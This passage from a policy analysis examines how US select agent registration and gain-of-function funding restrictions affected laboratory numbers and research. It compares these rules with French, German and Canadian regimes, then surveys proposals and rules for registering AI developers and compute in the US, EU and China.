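A fall in the number of laboratories is not enough to confirm this hypothesis about select agent research, because budget cuts shrink unregulated fields too. If it is right, small registered laboratories should leave first, soon after losing a grant, while laboratories of the same size working on similar unlisted organisms should survive equal cuts.

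The government could test this by matching the dates of registrations and withdrawals with each organisation's grants. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* gives yearly totals for fiscal 2008 to 2025. But the categories overlap, and NIH (2026) warns that some apparent cuts in 2025 are not real, because it changed its method for that year to reduce double counting.

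Another shift in funding may soon test the hypothesis. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with NIH, research money would move to a military office, which would award contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. Members of Congress have objected, according to *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. If small university laboratories lose grants while the registration rules stay the same, their withdrawals would support the hypothesis, provided that similar unregistered laboratories continue their work.

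### Does the timing fit?

The number of registered entities did not fall when biodefence funding stopped growing. *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Gottron and Shea, 2009), a report for Congress, gives a count of 386 in February 2009, five years after research budgets had levelled off. The number was over 400 at the end of 2012, then fell to 291 by the end of 2015.

A slow loss of purchasing power should have produced a slow decline, beginning well before 2012. The sudden drop fits better with the 2012 rule, which introduced Tier 1 requirements and changed the list. Funding may still have had a delayed effect, since grants last several years and universities were still opening laboratories planned during the boom. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put federal spending on containment buildings from 2001 to 2008, including the 2008 request, at about $1.9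 billion for improvements and at least 20 new facilities.

The number of people with access began to fall earlier. Gottron and Shea put it at 15,300 in February 2009. By the end of 2012, before the Tier 1 security requirements took effect, it had fallen 14% to 13,171. Organisations may have cut staff as their grants bought less, but kept their registrations until the new rule made them more expensive or unnecessary.

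Total NIH funding doesn't explain the decline since 2015 well, because its purchasing power grew every year from 2016 to 2023, while the number on the register fell from 291 to 226. Biodefence may have received a smaller share of that growth, especially once Covid-19 drew money and virologists elsewhere. NIH's funding figures by category would show whether it did.

The types of organisation that left also matter. The table compares the counts for 2009 and the end of 2024. It combines companies and private non-profit bodies because the 2009 count did.

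| Type of entity | February 2009 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 117 | 82 | −30% |
| State and local government | 127 | 66 | −48% |
| Federal government | 71 | 31 | −56% |
| Private | 71 | 51 | −28% |
| Total | 386 | 230 | −40% |

Government laboratories account for 101 of the 156 lost registrations and academic ones for only 35, so small university groups that could no longer afford to comply can't be the main explanation. State laboratories also had a funding problem. Sell and Watson report that the 2014 budget request for state and local preparedness was 30% below actual spending in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. But these laboratories are also small, with about 15 approved people each, and the fixed costs of compliance would hurt small laboratories most.

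In a few cases the link between enforcement and withdrawal is direct. According to Gottron and Shea, the health department's inspector general examined eight state, local, private and commercial laboratories and found that none fully complied with the rules. Three then gave up their registrations. Eleven of 15 universities also fell short, but Gottron and Shea mention no withdrawals among them. The numbers are small, and the three laboratories may have had little use for their agents. Still, they had kept their registrations until an investigation revealed how much full compliance would require.

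### France, Germany and Canada

Comparing countries with different rules could help separate the effects of regulation from those of American funding. France is the best documented of the strict cases because of *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024), a history of anthrax research at the Paris institute by a scientist who worked there. French law requires authorisation for work with listed microbes and toxins (MOT). Under the 2023 version, violators can face five to seven years in prison and fines of €375,000 to €750,000.

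The French rules covered ordinary laboratory materials as well as live organisms. Any sample that might contain more than 500 base pairs of anthrax DNA, a tiny fraction of the bacterium's genome, counted as regulated material. Scientists had to declare it, track it and store it in a restricted area. At first this applied even when an unlisted microbe contained the identical sequence. Molecules purified from anthrax could count too, including ATP, which every living cell uses for energy. Officials later made the rules more precise.

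Goossens writes that many laboratories did not want to take on the endless tracking, and that part of France's collection of strains was destroyed. Waiting for authorisations could delay urgent work, such as testing a treatment. Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015. Goossens worries that the unwritten knowledge of how to grow the bacteria and prepare their spores will disappear with the people who had it.

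He does not claim that the MOT rules caused the closure, and there were other pressures. Rules on animal experiments, level 3 laboratories and genetically modified organisms became stricter in the same period, and research funding had shifted towards projects of two or three years. The institute had also let its anthrax research lapse from the early 1970s until 1986, long before any such rules existed. His essay is good evidence of what the rules required but weaker evidence of their effect, because it is one scientist's account, which he describes as personal and sometimes subjective.

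Germany did not pass new biosecurity laws after 2001. Morse, drawing on work by Jonathan Tucker, explains that the country treated bioterrorism mainly as a public health problem and relied on its existing biosafety laws. A 1900 law already required scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence, and later laws covered genetic engineering, workplace safety and infectious disease. Germany can therefore only show what happens when a country that already has licensing adds no security regime.

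The German case has so far been a comparison of laws, with no figures for laboratories, newcomers or papers. Comparing anthrax research in France and Germany would be more useful than comparing either country with the United States, because neither is likely to have had a funding boom on the American scale. If French output fell after the MOT rules while German output held steady, regulation would be a more plausible cause. But Institut Pasteur did so much of France's anthrax research that one decision by its managers could account for much of the difference.

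Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 has required most laboratories that work with human pathogens to hold a federal licence since December 2015. Goossens names Canada, France and Singapore as countries with highly stringent rules. But comparing the number of Canadian licences with the American register would be misleading, because the Act also covers many common bacteria, so the number mostly reflects ordinary hospital, university and company laboratories.

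Under the Canadian Act, a laboratory needs a licence to work with either *Klebsiella* or anthrax, but only the anthrax laboratory also needs security clearances for its staff. Researchers could compare the two kinds of laboratory before and after December 2015 to help isolate the effect of the extra security.

### What changes to the list could reveal

Changes to the select agent list are more promising than comparisons between countries, because they alter the rules for some organisms and leave similar ones alone in the same country and year. Researchers could compare papers, newcomers and laboratories for both groups before and after each change. If L stands for the number of papers on the newly listed organism and U for the number on a similar unlisted one, the estimated effect of listing is:

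effect = (L after ÷ L before) ÷ (U after ÷ U before) − 1

Suppose papers on the listed organism fall from 40 a year to 30, while those on the unlisted one rise from 50 to 60, or by 20%. Had papers on the listed organism also risen by 20%, there would have been 48 a year, so the estimated effect of the rules is a 37.5% reduction, from 48 to 30. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if papers on both organisms would have followed the same trend without the rules.

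Pillai and colleagues' study of 73 pathogens, which includes current, former and never-listed agents, suggests several comparisons.

| Change | Organism affected | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2012 | SARS coronavirus | Other human coronaviruses | MERS appeared in 2012 and Covid-19 in 2019, and both drew scientists and money |
| Removed in 2012 | The fungi that cause valley fever | *Histoplasma*, another fungus that infects the lungs | Valley fever is mostly a regional disease, so the fields are small |
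| Placed in Tier 1 in 2012 | Anthrax, plague and others | Listed agents outside Tier 1 | Agents chosen as likely weapons also had priority for research money |
| Removed in 2025 | Three species of *Brucella* | The bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, which officials also considered removing but kept | Laboratories had expected the change since 2020, and papers take years to appear |

Comparing Tier 1 agents with the rest can isolate the effect of the extra security only if the analysis accounts for each organism's funding. Both groups had been under the same rules from 2003 until the split, but NIAID had already put anthrax, plague, smallpox and botulism in its highest research category. An analysis that ignored funding could mistake a cut in NIAID's support for an effect of Tier 1.

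Some comparisons are possible within a single virus. For example, the list includes subtypes 1AB and 1C of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus but not 1D and 1E, and scientists study all four with much the same methods. But a laboratory could respond to the rules by switching to an unlisted subtype. This would lower the count for listed subtypes and raise it for unlisted ones, making the effect look larger than the real loss of research. Counting the laboratories that switched would correct for this and be useful in itself.

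Another approach would be to compare pathogens just above and just below the cut-off for listing, using the scores that Pillai and colleagues gave each one. These pathogens should be similar apart from the rules. However, only a few are that close to the cut-off, and the government did not use these scores in its earlier decisions.

The Carnegie Mellon study, which used *Klebsiella* as its control, comes closest to such a comparison, but it examined the start of the strict regime, when funding also changed, rather than a later change to the list. *Klebsiella* research was also not completely isolated from the biodefence funding boom. NIAID reports that its funding for basic research on bacteria associated with sepsis and hospital infections rose 49% between 2000 and 2004, partly because of biodefence money.

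Organisms that received biodefence money but were not covered by the rules would be better controls for the funding boom. NIAID's outside funding for research on *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, rose 617% between 2000 and 2004. Funding rose 270% for *Salmonella* and 203% for *Listeria*. None of the three is a select agent. If papers per million dollars fell as sharply for these three as for anthrax, the likely cause would be the speed of the spending increase and not registration. If they fell much less, the case against the rules would be stronger, although anthrax research would still have included more of the expensive vaccine trials.

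### A stronger design from another policy

*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a study of federal investigations into scientists' foreign ties, shows what researchers can do with better data. It was first a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, and a journal published it in 2024. In August 2018, NIH asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost funding or their jobs.

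The researchers compared two groups of American life scientists. The first was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries in those years, but with nobody in China up to 2018. The researchers tracked both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021 and treated 2019 as the first year the investigations could have had an effect.

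Scientists with Chinese partners were more productive to begin with, averaging 5.9 biomedical papers a year against 3.0 in the comparison group. The researchers therefore compared each scientist with their own earlier record, allowed for events that affected everyone in a given year, and reweighted the groups to make their earlier output and backgrounds similar. They also checked that the two groups' output had not already been diverging before the investigations.

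After 2018, scientists with past Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group. Citations to their biomedical papers fell by 10.1%, and citations to all their papers fell by 10.5%. The decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on collaboration with China, as we would expect if the investigations caused it. It also began in 2019, before the pandemic. Covid-19 may still have contributed to the later years, because China's restrictions disrupted work with Chinese partners in particular. Some of the lost citations may also reflect fewer Chinese scientists citing former colleagues, rather than worse research.

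There were far too few known investigations to directly cause a decline across 35,140 people. Universities with publicised cases fared no differently from others, and some of the 12 scientists interviewed had become less willing to start projects with partners in China. Fear evidently affected people nobody had accused. Fear of an accidental violation could affect select agent researchers in the same way.

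The size of the effect does not transfer to registration, because an investigation is a different kind of burden. An investigation comes without warning after the work has begun and threatens a person's career, while registration requirements are known in advance and much of the work of complying comes before the research starts. Jia and colleagues found losses at most institutions and among scientists at different career stages and levels of productivity, whereas the fixed cost of complying with registration rules should fall hardest on small groups and newcomers.

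## Did oversight of dual-use research narrow the field?

Oversight of dual-use research almost certainly shrank the small field of experiments that make dangerous pathogens more dangerous. There is little sign that it left the field to a few incumbents, because by late 2024 NIH was not funding anyone to do these experiments. The two largest known stoppages affected 18 federal grants or contracts in 2014 and 40 projects in 2025.

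### Conditions on federal money

Most of the dispute is about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Much of this research is routine, such as adapting a flu virus to infect mice so that scientists can test a drug on them. The controversial experiments take a pathogen that could start a pandemic and make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist and former federal adviser, estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying work, a handful of them in the United States (Undark, *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*).

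Officials or committees apply the conditions on federal grants one project at a time, and there is no general register of the laboratories or scientists involved. A company that uses its own money to alter an unlisted virus is generally subject to neither these conditions nor the select agent rules.

Without a register there are no annual totals, so the numbers below come from scattered sources and use different units.

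| Step | What it did | Projects known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | Required agencies, then institutions, to review dual-use research of concern | No public total |
| October 2014 pause | Stopped funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | 18 grants or contracts at 14 or more institutions |
| 2017 framework | Sent the riskiest proposals to a federal committee | At least two refusals; total reviewed unknown |
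| 2024 policy | Extended outside review to more kinds of experiment | No public total |
| May 2025 order | Suspended "dangerous" gain-of-function research | 40 paused |
| July 2026 policy | Banned funding for it and set up a single review body | The 40 stay paused until new procedures are ready |

### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

The first of these policies followed two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined part of the virus with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands passed a modified H5N1 virus from ferret to ferret. Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. NIH had funded both. A federal advisory board first recommended removing some details from the papers, then voted in 2012 in favor of publishing them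 in full.

Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in 2012 and 2013. Meanwhile, the government introduced its policy on dual-use research of concern. The institutional version, issued in 2014 and in force from 2015, covered 15 agents and seven types of experiment. It made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying risky work.

In the summer of 2014, the CDC may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and it admitted that it had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storeroom. On 17 October, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

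The pause affected few projects. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, reported that NIAID had sent letters to at least 14 institutions holding 18 grants or contracts. These were a small share of NIAID's research, since it had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal 2013 alone. Imperiale and Casadevall, in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens*, put the number at two dozen studies. The figures may agree, since one grant can pay for several studies. Agency heads could exempt urgent work, but Shea was writing five weeks into the pause and gave no count of exemptions.

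Shea's figures also allow a rough estimate of concentration. If each award counts equally and 14 to 18 institutions held the 18 awards, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between 0.06 and 0.12, and no institution held more than five awards. The paused work was therefore spread fairly evenly. However, some of it later turned out to be low-risk, and the core of the field was probably more concentrated. There is no comparable figure for later years.

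### Two proposals under the 2017 framework

The government lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals for research that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. NIH's experts first judged whether a proposal was worth funding. An anonymous committee in the health department then weighed its risks and benefits.

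Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, wanted to study H7N9 bird flu, which had caused nearly 1,600 confirmed human infections and about 600 deaths since 2013. He had found that the virus could sometimes spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages, picking up new mutations on the way. In 2018 he proposed putting those mutations into H7N9 to see whether they made it more transmissible.

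According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, the review of Sutton's proposed work took three years and ended in a refusal. NIH let him work only with a weakened strain. His team tested it in laboratory dishes and identified mutations that changed the virus, but he still doesn't know whether they help it spread.

Another scientist, whom Undark did not name, applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the Covid-19 virus. The team planned to use a weakened version of the original Wuhan strain and argued that it could not compete with the strains already circulating. NIH sent the proposal for special review anyway. The team spent hundreds of hours preparing the documents without a template and submitted them in January 2024. The committee rejected the proposal that July, 29 months after the application, partly because the results might no longer be useful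 after so long.

Imperiale looked at a description of this case and said he would need more information to judge the risk, but that the process had been too slow. Two refusals can't show how often the committee rejected applications, particularly since disappointed applicants have more reason than successful ones to talk to journalists.

NIH told Undark in late 2024 that it was funding no studies likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Refusals and scientists' decisions not to apply may both have contributed. But there had never been many such studies, so their absence is weaker evidence of deterrence than it would be in a large field.

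The government announced a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It would have sent more kinds of experiment to outside reviewers and required institutions to report more safety breaches. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it, so it had little time to affect research.

### From suspension to prohibition

The 2025 order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH issued its *Implementation Update* (2025) two days later and a second notice in June that set out what it would terminate or suspend. According to the University of Maine's guide for its researchers, *Biosafety* (2025), NIH defined the category as research on an agent "with the potential to cause disease by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". That definition could cover an agent with no prospect of causing a pandemic.

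The only total for 2025 comes from a Chinese news site, 虎嗅网, whose *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped, although it was not directly connected with altering a pathogen. By that count, the 2025 suspension affected about twice as many projects as the 2014 pause, and many were outside the small group of experiments that had caused the original alarm.

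The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research on any disease-causing agent if the research could seriously harm society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these results:

- making the agent more harmful;
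- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The item on hosts could cover the routine adaptation of a virus to mice. Such work falls outside the ban only if it could not seriously harm society, and officials must judge this without a fixed list of agents. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Huxiu (虎嗅网) that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

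Research that might produce one of the seven results can still receive funding if a single government-wide review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The body should normally finish its review within 90 days of receiving the documents. It must report its recommendations publicly every year, which should finally give outsiders a count of reviews.

The body had to be created by 18 October 2026, and agencies had to issue their guidance by 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements and the body exists. NIH does not appear to have issued those requirements by early December.

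The policy could still concentrate the research that remains legal to fund. An institution needs a review committee of at least five qualified people with no conflicts of interest, which large universities can assemble more easily. It also needs a designated contact, annual training and records of compliance. These requirements impose mostly fixed costs, like those of select agent registration. The policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One part requires it only where research has the potential to be dangerous, while another requires it at every institution that receives any federal money for life sciences. Under the second, a small college with one grant to study plant roots would need a committee too.

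### What 7,000 papers show

The largest count of this research covers far more than the dozen laboratories in Imperiale's estimate. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 that involved strengthening or weakening a pathogen (*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, 2023).

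The researchers began with PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical records, and used its subject labels to narrow the search to 159,227 candidate papers. Experts wrote 201 rules for recognising relevant work, such as counting the word "recombinant" in a paper's favour and "human trial" against it. The researchers used these rules to label papers roughly, then trained a neural network on the labels. Finally, specialists read a sample of 488 papers to record the pathogens, methods and authors' institutions.

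The classifier was good at finding relevant papers but also flagged many irrelevant ones. Its recall was 0.80, meaning that it found about four in five of the papers it should have found. Its precision was 0.58, so 42% of the papers it flagged did not fit the definition. The usual correction is:

estimated true number = papers flagged × precision ÷ recall

If 7,000 is the number the classifier flagged, the true number is about 5,100. If the researchers had already corrected for errors, 7,000 stands.

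American institutions contributed to about 53% of the sampled papers and Chinese institutions to about 21%, with joint papers counted for both countries. About two-thirds of the papers involved more than one institution. Nearly twice as many studies weakened a pathogen as strengthened one, and 29% did both. Only 2% infected ferrets. Most used pathogens suitable for biosafety level 2, and fewer than 1% used level 4 pathogens. A rule covering everything that fits this definition would mostly affect ordinary microbiology.

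Schuerger and colleagues published no yearly trend or count by institution, so their study can't show whether the 2014 pause reduced the number of papers or concentrated them in fewer institutions. It also ends too early to cover the 2025 suspension. The 53% American share is a single average over more than two decades, so it doesn't show whether that share rose or fell. The study also omits unpublished company research and papers in languages other than English.

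Even a yearly count might not show what happened to the riskiest work. Suppose a dozen laboratories each publish two such papers a year. The full set averages about 310 papers a year, so if half of those laboratories stopped, the total would fall by only 12, or 4%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation and the classifier's errors. A better test would track American papers on the three groups of viruses named in the 2014 pause and compare them with papers on similar viruses that the pause did not cover.

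### Did the pauses drive young scientists away?

Imperiale and Casadevall predicted in December 2014 that the field would lose its young scientists because of the pause. They expected students and postdoctoral researchers to move to other projects when theirs stopped and to be reluctant to return. They also expected talented newcomers to avoid a subject that was controversial, unpredictable and heavily restricted. For this reason they worried more about stopping existing projects than about delaying new ones.

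Both had signed a public statement calling for an assessment of the risks and benefits, though neither supported a moratorium. They also warned that the pause had no end date and might drag on. Officials had hoped to settle a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted about three years, long enough to take up much of a doctorate or an entire postdoctoral post.

Seema Lakdawala's career fits the prediction fairly well. As a postdoctoral researcher at NIH in 2014, she spent about a month helping check hundreds of thousands of flu samples after the safety scares. When she opened her laboratory in Pittsburgh the next year, she cut back her work on dangerous pathogens. In 2017 university safety officers mistook a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses for select agents and brought police to confiscate them. She hired a lawyer after the FBI called. She told Undark that the university eventually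 acknowledged the viruses weren't dangerous. The university said it had followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids such risks but still runs a virology laboratory, at Emory University.

Sutton also stayed in science but changed direction. He told Undark that he was no longer conducting or planning gain-of-function research. His case is good evidence that a long review can push a scientist to give up this kind of experiment. It is weaker evidence about students who had yet to choose a field, because he already had his own laboratory when he made the proposal.

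Other scientists describe shorter interruptions. Christopher Brooke, at the University of Illinois, had a grant put on hold for a few months over a flu strain he considered low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. Felicia Goodrum, at the University of Arizona, knew colleagues who had halted research for up to six months during review. Their graduate students, she noted, still had to finish their degrees.

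These accounts make the prediction plausible, but nobody has counted the trainees who left or never applied. Schuerger and colleagues surveyed researchers and other specialists in 2022 but received only 14 responses, five of them incomplete, a response rate of about 4%. Some respondents complained about uninformed regulators and vague definitions. So few replies can't show how common those views were, and the survey didn't ask whether people had changed fields.

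To test whether the pause drove trainees out of virology, researchers would have to track the students and postdoctoral researchers on the 18 paused awards and on similar flu and coronavirus awards that continued. If those on the paused awards left the field more often, the pause would be a likely cause. But if each award had two trainees, the paused group would include only 36 people, and a few unusual careers could change the result.

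The 2026 policy probably gives newcomers more to fear. A researcher who unexpectedly produces a dangerous result must stop work and notify officials within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result can be banned from federal life-science funding for up to five years. An established scientist might survive a ban with other money or a permanent post, but a new laboratory would probably close.

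### When a smaller field is the aim

Supporters of strict oversight can accept all of this and still call the policy a success. If an experiment could start a pandemic and offers little in return, they want fewer people to do it. The current policy explicitly pursues that aim for dangerous gain-of-function research, calling for such work to cease worldwide, whoever funds it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, presents the explicit prohibition as the first of its kind.

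The disagreement is largely about whether mutations found in a laboratory help predict what viruses do in nature. Lipsitch doubts that they do. He points to a drug-resistant flu virus that spread around the world carrying a mutation virologists had already studied. The mutation crippled the virus in their experiments but became an advantage as the common flu strain evolved. He also argues that the H5N1 ferret experiments produced no new information that could have been used to develop countermeasures for people.

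Sutton answers that a mutation's effect matters more than the exact mutation. Kawaoka and Fouchier found different mutations, but all the important ones were in the same surface protein and had similar effects on how the virus spread. Researchers now check that protein in new H5N1 viruses and prioritize the worrying viruses when they develop vaccines. If Sutton is right, the experiments had some practical value, although that doesn't mean they were worth the risk.

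Researchers can answer some of the same questions with safer alternatives. With the weakened H7N9 strain, Sutton could find mutations that changed the virus but couldn't determine whether they made it transmissible, his original question. Imperiale, who had warned in 2014 about losing young scientists, told Undark that the rarity of the riskiest experiments suggests they aren't needed most of the time.

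A fall in the number of these experiments is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by oversight. The clearer losses are in research that few people wanted to stop, such as Pekosz's work on seasonal flu or, in 2014, efforts to develop mice and other rodents for testing SARS and MERS treatments. The tuberculosis projects paused in 2025 may also count, depending on what each involved. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the Chinese news site Huxiu that the 2026 policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The policy's exemption for essential medical products counts against so broad a claim, though researchers could still avoid legal work because they can't tell what is allowed.

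### Did the work become concentrated or move elsewhere?

The core of the field was concentrated before most of these rules existed. If it consisted of 12 equal laboratories, the Herfindahl index of concentration would be 0.083. For five equal laboratories in the United States, the index would be 0.20, and the departure of one would raise it to 0.25. A single retirement could cause the same increase, so changes in the index for a field this small are weak evidence about policy.

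The fixed costs of registration favour incumbents, but a funding ban may not. When the government stops funding a type of experiment, established laboratories lose their main source of money and may be hurt more than newcomers. Incumbents could still benefit in the work that remains open to review, because they have staff to complete the documents and other grants to support them while they wait, though neither effect has been measured.

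Blocked research would most naturally move to private funding. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research at every American organisation. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science money, such as many universities, must report risky work to their main funding agency each year, even when someone else pays for it. Institutions with no federal money, such as self-financed companies, have no duty to report. They are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing could affect their chances of federal funding later. State law may fill part of the gap, as in Florida, which banned some of this research in 2023.

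The same gap exists for synthetic DNA, which scientists can order from commercial suppliers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urges Congress to extend the new screening rules beyond federally funded science in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

No known count shows that gain-of-function work has moved to companies. Companies may not publish this work, so a move could be hard to detect, but they would also need a reason to fund it. Making a bird flu virus spread between ferrets doesn't obviously lead to a product. Vaccine and drug research has more commercial value, and the policy does not prohibit developing essential vaccines and drugs.

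The claim that work has moved abroad also rests mostly on predictions. Shea listed such a move as a possible result of the 2014 pause, and the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric gave the same warning a decade later. China's 21% share in the CSET study shows that it already had a substantial research base, but not that American restrictions enlarged it. A rising Chinese share wouldn't show that either, since China has expanded its science in many fields.

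Research that moves abroad could become less safe. Baric's team in North Carolina studied a hybrid coronavirus at biosafety level 3, while his former collaborators in Wuhan continued growing bat coronaviruses at level 2. This shows how much safety practice can differ between countries, but American rules did not push this work to Wuhan, where the laboratory was already studying these viruses.

American funding has also supported some of the foreign work, including Fouchier's ferret experiments in the Netherlands. The new policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern and for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. So some foreign projects may shrink along with American ones, unless their own governments or private funders replace the money.

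## What registration of AI developers and compute exists or is proposed?

Neither the United States nor the European Union legally requires companies to get approval before training or releasing a general-purpose AI model. Their rules mostly require developers to identify themselves, publish safety documents or hire outside auditors. China tests chatbots before the public may use them, and critics say the US government began doing something similar in 2026 without a law authorizing it. A detailed American proposal in 2024 would have created a register of computing clusters, but the government dropped it.

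As with the pathogen rules, some AI measures require only notice and others require approval. Disclosure and audit rules fall between these in strictness. Disclosure rules make a company publish or hand over information about its models and their risks, and audit rules bring in outsiders to check that information. Some AI rules have misleading names, as select agent "registration" does.

### Models, training compute and clusters

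An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators need a fixed test for a category that keeps moving, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, a common estimate is:

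training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in most American rules.

A computing cluster is a group of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one training job. Regulators measure a cluster by its speed, in operations per second, and a model by the total number of operations used to train it. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second have a combined maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Chips rarely run at full speed during training. At 40% of the maximum, this cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

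Training compute is easy to estimate before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that better algorithms may let later models match today's best with less compute. It recommends that regulators eventually move to a definition based on capabilities.

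### Early proposals for a register

In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly suggested a lighter measure than licensing in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would give a government office confidential details of their large models, so that officials would know who was building what before deciding on stricter rules.

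*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a register that would record each frontier model's architecture, size, training compute and data. Developers would not need permission to train a model, but other businesses could not lawfully use it unless it was registered. This ban would be the main means of enforcement, with fines as a secondary penalty.

The US government came closest to registering both models and clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports on both. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. The rule would have applied to companies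 that:

- trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months;
- had, or planned to have within six months, a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with chips linked at over 300 gigabits per second.

These companies would have notified the department every quarter. The department would then have sent them questions, such as how they protected their model weights and what their safety tests had found, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

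Commerce never finalised the rule. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day in office, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, and no later American measure has revived the register of clusters. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor and New York's law cover only developers, according to CSIS. Chip export licences and checks on cloud customers restrict who may use computing power, but they don't give the government a record of who owns each large American cluster.

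The EU keeps a database of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators report their energy and water use, but not what anyone trains there.

### Notification in the EU and filing in China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Notification does not require the provider to stop training or delay a release.

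The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Notification itself takes little work, but providers of models above the threshold also have more demanding continuing duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

China's system has no compute threshold. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The underlying rules on algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after it launches a service. In practice, however, regulators test the model behind a chatbot or similar service and the company waits for clearance before launching it to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

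The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 generative AI services that had completed its filing process by the end of 2024. Companies that build a product on someone else's cleared model can use a simpler local procedure. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, including those used for research or inside a company. American proposals increasingly cover internal use, because a model may be dangerous before anyone sells it.

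### California, New York and Illinois

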